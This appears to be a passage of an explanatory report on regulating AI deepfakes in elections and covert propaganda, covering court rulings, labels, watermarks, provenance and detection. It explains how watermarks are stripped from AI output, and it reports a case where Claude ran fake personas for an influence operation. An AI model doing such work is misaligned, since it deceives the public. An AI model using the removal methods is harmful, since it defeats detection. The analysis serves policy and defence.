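Some victims pay for help and lose their money. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to people being blackmailed with sexual images. The agency alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the blackmailers and end the blackmail. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

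Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act without waiting for complaints and to make it easier for victims to sue together. Since 2014, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation has searched for child abuse images without waiting for reports, so children don't have to find and report each picture themselves. This is harder to do for adults, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A public body could instead take one verified statement from a victim, then search for the images, send removal requests and follow up with platforms on her behalf. The Take It Down Act already allows an authorised person to make requests for a victim, so in the United States this would need funding more than a new law.

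## What can be done about synthetic political ads and covert propaganda?

Governments can regulate synthetic political ads fairly directly because the sponsor's name is on the ad. Covert campaigns hide their sponsors, so requiring them to label their fakes won't work. It is up to platforms, AI companies and governments to stop these campaigns.

### Disclosure rules and bans in US states

By August 2026, 31 US states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Courts had permanently blocked two of them, in California and Hawaii, which left 29 in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Twenty-six of those states require sponsors to disclose AI use. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year.

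Laws with a time limit usually cover the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Texas's ban covers only 30 days. Some states specify the label's text size. Colorado also requires sponsors to record the AI tool and the date in the file's metadata, which viewers don't normally see. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that some states, including Montana and Virginia, let people sue over AI imitations of their face or voice.

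Most of these laws apply only to fakes that could convince a reasonable person, and many exempt satire. Oregon is now finding the reasonable-person test hard to apply.

### Oregon's first test case

Jonathan Lockwood, who sought the Republican nomination for Democrat Janelle Bynum's seat in Congress, posted AI videos about her without labelling them as AI. In one, Bynum and Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, menace terrified children beside a statue of a winged goat. In another, Bynum wears a McDonald's uniform, hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room and says, "Don't let me down." A Democratic candidate from another district complained on 15 May, and state officials began investigating (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*).

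Oregon's law requires a disclosure on any campaign communication that includes "synthetic media". Under the Oregon Legislature's text of the bill, the media must show a scene that never happened but lead a reasonable person to believe that it shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct. It must also give a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version".

The goat video probably fails the first condition, since Kotek's eyes glow red and Bynum has claws. The locker-room video is a closer case because nothing supernatural happens in it, but the uniform is exaggerated and the doors swing unnaturally. Commenters on both videos pointed out that they were AI-made. Even a realistic fake might fail the second condition, because a fully generated video has no original to compare it with. Lawmakers seem to have been thinking of doctored recordings.

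Lockwood denies breaking the law and notes that the law exempts satire. If a court disagrees, he could be fined up to $10,000. The investigation was still open on 12 August, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). By then he had lost the primary and the goat video had drawn more than 300,000 views, so any penalty will come too late to affect the election.

The law depends on complaints, and politicians are the most motivated to file them. The first complaint under Colorado's deepfake disclosure law came from a state senator, Cathy Kipp, over a libertarian think tank's video (Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*). Such complaints may be valid, but a candidate can also use one to harass a rival.

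### Why courts have struck down some of these laws

California's AB 2839 covered digitally altered media that looked authentic and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, had challenged it along with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

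Because the law restricted political speech on the basis of its content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny. Under this test, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would protect it. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. The law failed because of how it went about it:

- It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.
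- It required only a likelihood of harm, whereas defamation and fraud usually require actual harm.
- Anyone who received a fake could sue, not just the candidate it showed.
- California had not proved that milder measures, such as fact-checking or existing defamation law, would fail.

The law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer. Lyons (2025) recounts in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* that Mendez found this compelled disclaimer was also unconstitutional and "would kill the joke". The lettering rules could make the disclaimer fill a phone's whole screen. The courts in California and Hawaii objected to much more than the lack of an exemption for satire, which is the reason Wiley Rein's guide gives for their rulings.

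The weakest part of Mendez's reasoning is his confidence in milder measures. He cited evidence that crowd-sourced notes on X and the chatbot Grok were already workable for correcting misinformation. Since then, a note on X has wrongly labelled genuine footage of Mel Gibson as fake, and chatbots have repeated a false accusation against James Talarico. But California had the burden of proof, so a future law might survive with better evidence that corrections don't work.

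In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law for similar reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The law allowed labelled fakes, but a video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Park also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess how much "risk" of changing voters' behaviour would make an ad illegal. Hawaii has since passed a law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

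The Montana case concerned fakes that anybody could have made in Photoshop. A political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs and sent them out on flyers. Three candidates complained to the state. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law probably violated the First Amendment, but protected only the committee and its treasurer, so the state can still enforce the law against others (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The order let the committee run its planned general-election ads (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The law applied only to negative ads (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026), so it was one-sided in the same way as California's.

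Minnesota's ban is harsher than any of these, since a candidate for state or local office who breaks it loses the nomination or the office. It is still in force, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) describes the appeal court's reasoning. Kohls could not challenge the law because his videos carried a parody label and so weren't deepfakes under it. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared one without the label, could challenge it, but the court refused to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months to sue after voting for it herself.

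Minnesota tried to show that corrections can't keep up with deepfakes, the kind of evidence California lacked. But one of its experts used ChatGPT on his declaration, which cited a journal article that didn't exist, and the judge excluded the declaration. The case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X, according to a page by Kohls's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024). In December 2025 a judge declined to rule early in X's favour because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*).

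Section 230, which protects platforms, is another obstacle for laws that put the burden on them. California's AB 2655 would have made social networks remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours, but Mendez struck it down too because it conflicted with Section 230, according to the Denver Gazette's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. In Minnesota, a judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the state's ban (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The rulings may differ because Minnesota punishes whoever shares a fake, while California told platforms what to remove.

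A narrower law would have a better chance. Mendez suggested banning demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or letting only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. The ban would let the state punish messages like the fake Biden phone message. The right to sue might help Jon Ossoff, since an ad showed him making a damaging remark he never made. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed public figures to sue over deliberately altered quotations if the meaning materially changes. But a defamation case usually takes much longer than an election campaign.

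### What federal agencies and Congress have done

No federal law requires a label on an AI-made political ad. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) voted not to write new rules and instead explained how its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to AI (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Two commissioners described the ban as "technology neutral" (*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*).

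Despite its broad wording, the ban mainly covers campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent and people who pretend to raise money for a candidate. The Senate Republicans' video faked Talarico reading his old posts, but it didn't hide who had made it, so the ban probably doesn't cover it.

The FEC can't enforce much at present. It needs four votes to open an investigation, and in April 2026 it told a court that it had lacked enough members to do so since 1 May 2025 (FEC, 2026). NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported that the commission had issued no fines in the 2026 fiscal year. The limit for bringing a case is five years, so some complaints may expire before the FEC can rule on them.

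The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone calls, proposed in July 2024 to require television and radio stations to announce when a political ad contained AI-made content. It did not adopt the rule, which would have excluded online ads. Federal law generally bars stations from censoring a candidate's own ads, so a station that spots a fake in one usually has to broadcast the ad anyway.

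The FCC has been more effective with phone calls. In February 2024 it ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls, and it later fined the consultant behind the fake Biden message. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in June 2025.

Senators from both parties have introduced bills to ban deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates or to require labels, but Congress has not passed any. House Democrats said in August that they would push for a law on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power. The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress want to override state AI laws. Public Citizen opposes this because there is no federal protection to replace them.

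### How the EU regulates political ads

The EU's main law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, deals with who paid for an ad and whom it targets. Since October 2025, it has required political ads to carry a label naming the sponsor and a notice with details such as how much the sponsor spent. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target these ads online. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political ads in the three months before an election.

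Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. This reduces the number of paid fakes on their services but also pushes political messages into ordinary posts, which have no sponsor label or public archive of spending.

The AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, although for obvious satire or fiction the disclosure may be discreet enough not to spoil the work. CaraComp's *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026) points out that this duty doesn't give anyone a right to have a fake removed. The duty applies all year and covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, so it avoids the one-sidedness that Mendez objected to in California. A US court might still reject such a requirement as compelled speech.

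### Do labels work?

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found that 69% of the AI ads it had counted by September had no AI disclaimer, and that these accounted for 78% of the spending. Even when an ad has a disclaimer, viewers may miss it. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that an ad from Ken Paxton's campaign showed a synthetic Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis, with an AI notice that appeared only after 20 seconds, too late for anyone who had already scrolled past.

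Research on other kinds of advertising suggests that people often overlook labels. In experiments by Wojdynski and Evans (2016), fewer than one in ten people recognised a sponsored news article as advertising, even though it was labelled. People noticed the label more often when it was in the middle of the article than at the top. Reading an article is different from watching a video, but the result suggests that a rule should specify where and when a label appears, as well as its wording.

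People who do notice an AI label become more sceptical of the content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate even if it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect, so most people evidently didn't take "AI-generated" to mean untrue. That is sensible, since plenty of AI-made content is accurate.

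A label also doesn't cancel the effect of what people have seen. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, after warning some of them that the video was fake. Many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. This is probably the best evidence for Cailin O'Connor's suggestion that an obviously synthetic attack ad can still damage its target, although the experiments didn't involve politicians.

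Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be slightly more accurate. They called this the "implied truth effect". Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with AI labels in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. The labels made false claims with AI-generated pictures less credible, as intended, but they also made true claims with AI-generated pictures less credible and false claims with genuine photographs more credible.

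If honest advertisers always label AI content, people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. AI labels could therefore make people more likely to believe cheapfakes, such as a real photograph with a false caption, and the unlabeled fakes of covert campaigns. The effect on each item in these experiments was small, and a label still gives viewers true information. But a label that identifies what is false, such as "Talarico never said this", would be more useful than one that only discloses the use of AI.

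Campaigns have a reason to resist AI labels. In a 2024 experiment by Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University, viewers thought less of the candidate who made an attack ad when the ad carried an AI disclaimer. That may deter some campaigns from using AI, but it also rewards those that hide their use of it.

### Watermarks

The generator adds a watermark automatically, so the mark doesn't depend on the advertiser's honesty. Google's chatbot presumably identified the crowd in Jasmine Crockett's ad as AI-made by detecting such a mark.

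An invisible watermark for pictures usually involves two models trained together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels to encode a string of 0s and 1s, and the other learns to recover the string, even after somebody compresses or crops the picture. Suppose the string has 48 digits. An unmarked picture should match about 24 of them by chance. If the software reports a watermark only when at least 41 match, an unmarked picture has about a one in 3.2 million chance of being flagged, and a marked one can still be recognised when up to seven digits are wrong.

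A watermark is far more reliable than a detector that looks for accidental traces. A platform that scanned 100,000 unmarked pictures for watermarks would expect no false alarms, whereas a detector with a 5% error rate would flag 5,000.

Text watermarks work differently because text has no pixels to adjust. In a method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), software uses each word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half for the next word. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If T is the number of words and G the number of green ones, the score is

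z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

In an ordinary 200-word text, about 100 words should be green. If 130 are green, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in roughly one in 90,000 texts. Asking another model to reword the text removes most of the pattern, and a propagandist who translates articles or rewords posts may do the same unintentionally.

Image watermarks are harder to remove by accident and often survive a screenshot, because it copies the pixels. But Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that someone can deliberately remove many of them by adding noise to a picture and having a diffusion model clean it up. The result looks almost the same, but the model has redrawn the fine detail that contained the mark.

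Open-weight models are the larger problem. The original code for Stable Diffusion added a watermark in a separate step, which users could skip by deleting a line. Fernandez and colleagues (2023) instead trained the part of the model that draws the final picture to include a watermark in every picture. Hu and colleagues (2024) then removed that watermark by fine-tuning the model a little further. Watermarking therefore works only if the model's maker adds the watermark and the user doesn't remove it.

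People can also use watermarks to discredit genuine evidence. Anyone can upload a real photograph to an AI editor and ask for a trivial change, such as slightly brighter light, and the editor will mark the result as AI-made even though the scene is real. A watermark is good evidence that AI processed a picture, but not that the picture is misleading.

### Provenance records

A provenance record accompanies a file and says how it was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works in four steps:

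1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a short statement of what it did.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the file's contents and adds that to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a secret key, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
4. A platform or viewer recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature.

This fingerprint is much stricter than the ones used to find copies of intimate images, which tolerate small changes. If a single pixel changes, the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can write and sign a new record that refers to the old one, which gives the picture a documented history.

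The signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but the picture can still mislead. For example, a camera could sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, or of another picture on a screen.

Most pictures lose the records of their origin in ordinary use. A screenshot is a new file, so it has no such record, and many platforms discard the record when they compress an upload. Some companies therefore use a watermark to point to a copy of the record stored online. Anyone can remove the record in seconds, so a missing record is not evidence that a picture is real or fake.

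| | Watermark | Provenance record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who adds it | The AI company | The camera, editing program or AI generator |
| Who can read it | Usually the AI company, or people it gives the software to | Anyone with free software |
| After ordinary compression | Usually survives | Often lost |
| After a screenshot | Often survives | Lost |
| With an open-weight model | Users can skip it or train it away | Users can leave it out |

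Provenance records are therefore more useful for defending genuine pictures than for exposing fakes. A photographer like Ken Light would want to keep such a record because it could prove that a picture came from a camera on a particular date, but someone spreading a fake has no reason to keep one.

### Who has to add the marks, and do platforms show them?

The AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. Simple editing tools are exempt. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and those already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

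The duty covers open-weight models too. But a regulator can't make someone who runs a model at home keep the mark, so the law will mostly affect commercial services. That still matters for political ads, since campaigns tend to use well-known services and campaign consultants have businesses to protect.

Marking AI-generated content doesn't help ordinary viewers if platforms ignore the marks. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video containing a provenance record to eight social networks. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and only in the description, where few people would look. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. Some of the unlabelled posts were made with the platforms' own AI tools, so the problem can't have been purely technical.

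Both tests predate the new duties and need repeating. The AI Act requires AI companies to add marks but puts no general duty on platforms to display them. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect in August 2026, goes further. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance information they find. The Act will also bar sites that host AI models from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required marks. That could cover some of the open-weight models that labels and watermarks otherwise miss, although people can still download models elsewhere.

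### Finding covert campaigns by their behaviour

A covert campaign won't label its ads, and it can choose tools that don't add watermarks. But it still needs accounts, websites, servers and money, and each of these can link one part of the operation to another.

Investigators often start by looking for links between websites. Two sites that pretend to be unrelated local newspapers may share a server, an advertising account or a visitor-counting code. Any one of these links can have an innocent explanation. For example, thousands of sites use the same hosting company. A shared visitor-counting code is stronger evidence, because each code normally belongs to one customer.

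On social media, researchers look for accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose two accounts each post once an hour at random times. The second has about a 20 in 3,600 chance of posting within ten seconds before or after any given post by the first. In 100 posts, that should happen less than once. If it happens 20 times, the accounts are probably connected, or both are reacting to the same events.

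Pacheco and colleagues (2021) describe a general method for separating these explanations. Researchers record what each account shares, such as links, pictures or hashtags, and give rare items more weight than popular ones. They then connect any two accounts whose records are unusually similar and examine the clusters. Fans of the same politician may share the same popular article, but they are unlikely to share the same 30 obscure ones in the same order. Activists who openly coordinate can still look suspicious, so someone has to check the results.

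AI can weaken some of these methods by varying each account's style and timing, as Schroeder and colleagues warn. But an operator still has to register hundreds of accounts and run them from somewhere, and the accounts must all promote the same message to have any effect. Behavioural detection should therefore hold up better than detectors that judge one post at a time.

### Bans by AI companies and platforms

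AI companies can see the operator's instructions, which social networks can't. A request to write 20 comments in the voices of different Americans reveals more than the comments do. OpenAI regularly closes accounts used this way and publishes reports on them, including reports on the Chinese and Russian operations of 2026. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake personas. Claude wrote their posts and also decided when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts.

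These reports help platforms find the rest of a network, and they are one of the few sources of evidence on how propagandists use AI. But a company can report only what it catches on its own service, and it chooses which of those findings to publish. Outsiders can rarely check them.

An operator who loses an account can switch to an open-weight model. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, the Russian operation with hundreds of websites, was running its own modified versions of Meta's Llama 3. No AI company can block its access to those versions. Account bans therefore hinder careless operators more than determined ones.

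Platforms have more power over how widely propaganda spreads, because even an operator with its own model needs an audience. In early 2025 Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts in a network that targeted Romania. From April to June of that year, Google removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels linked to influence campaigns, more than 7,700 of them connected with China.

A campaign can continue after a platform removes thousands of its accounts. In 2023 Meta removed over 7,700 accounts belonging to a Chinese operation called Spamouflage, but in 2024 the operation was still posting about the US election. Accounts are easy to replace, and AI makes it easier to give new ones a plausible history. Removing an account with a large, real following does more damage, since an operator may need years to build another. Few covert campaigns have such accounts, so the most successful campaigns pay or persuade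 real influencers to spread their stories.

Platforms can't easily remove an influencer who sincerely believes a story. Tracing the funding works better. In September 2024 the US Justice Department accused two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT of secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that produced videos by well-known American commentators. The commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from, and no AI detector would have flagged their videos.

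### The loss of US government offices

Investigations like that one depend on subpoenas and intelligence that companies and universities don't have. In October 2024, a fake video seemed to show someone destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. The FBI and two other agencies publicly attributed it to Russia a day after it spread.

Since then the United States has closed or cut most of the offices that did this work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges for acting as an unregistered foreign agent to cases that resemble traditional espionage. The same month, the federal cybersecurity agency put its election disinformation staff on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, and in August the director of national intelligence announced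 plans to cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

Officials defended these decisions by arguing that the offices had helped to censor Americans. Government agencies had told platforms about posts they considered false, including some by Americans. The Supreme Court didn't settle whether such contacts were lawful, because it found in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

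Universities and private companies have filled only part of the gap. In 2024, Stanford's Internet Observatory, one of the best-known academic teams, lost most of its staff, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to track how posts spread. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

The censorship objection applies much more to asking platforms to remove posts than to naming a foreign sponsor. A government office could publish its evidence about who runs a campaign and let platforms and readers decide how to respond. This would also address the central wrong in covert propaganda, which is that the speaker is hidden.
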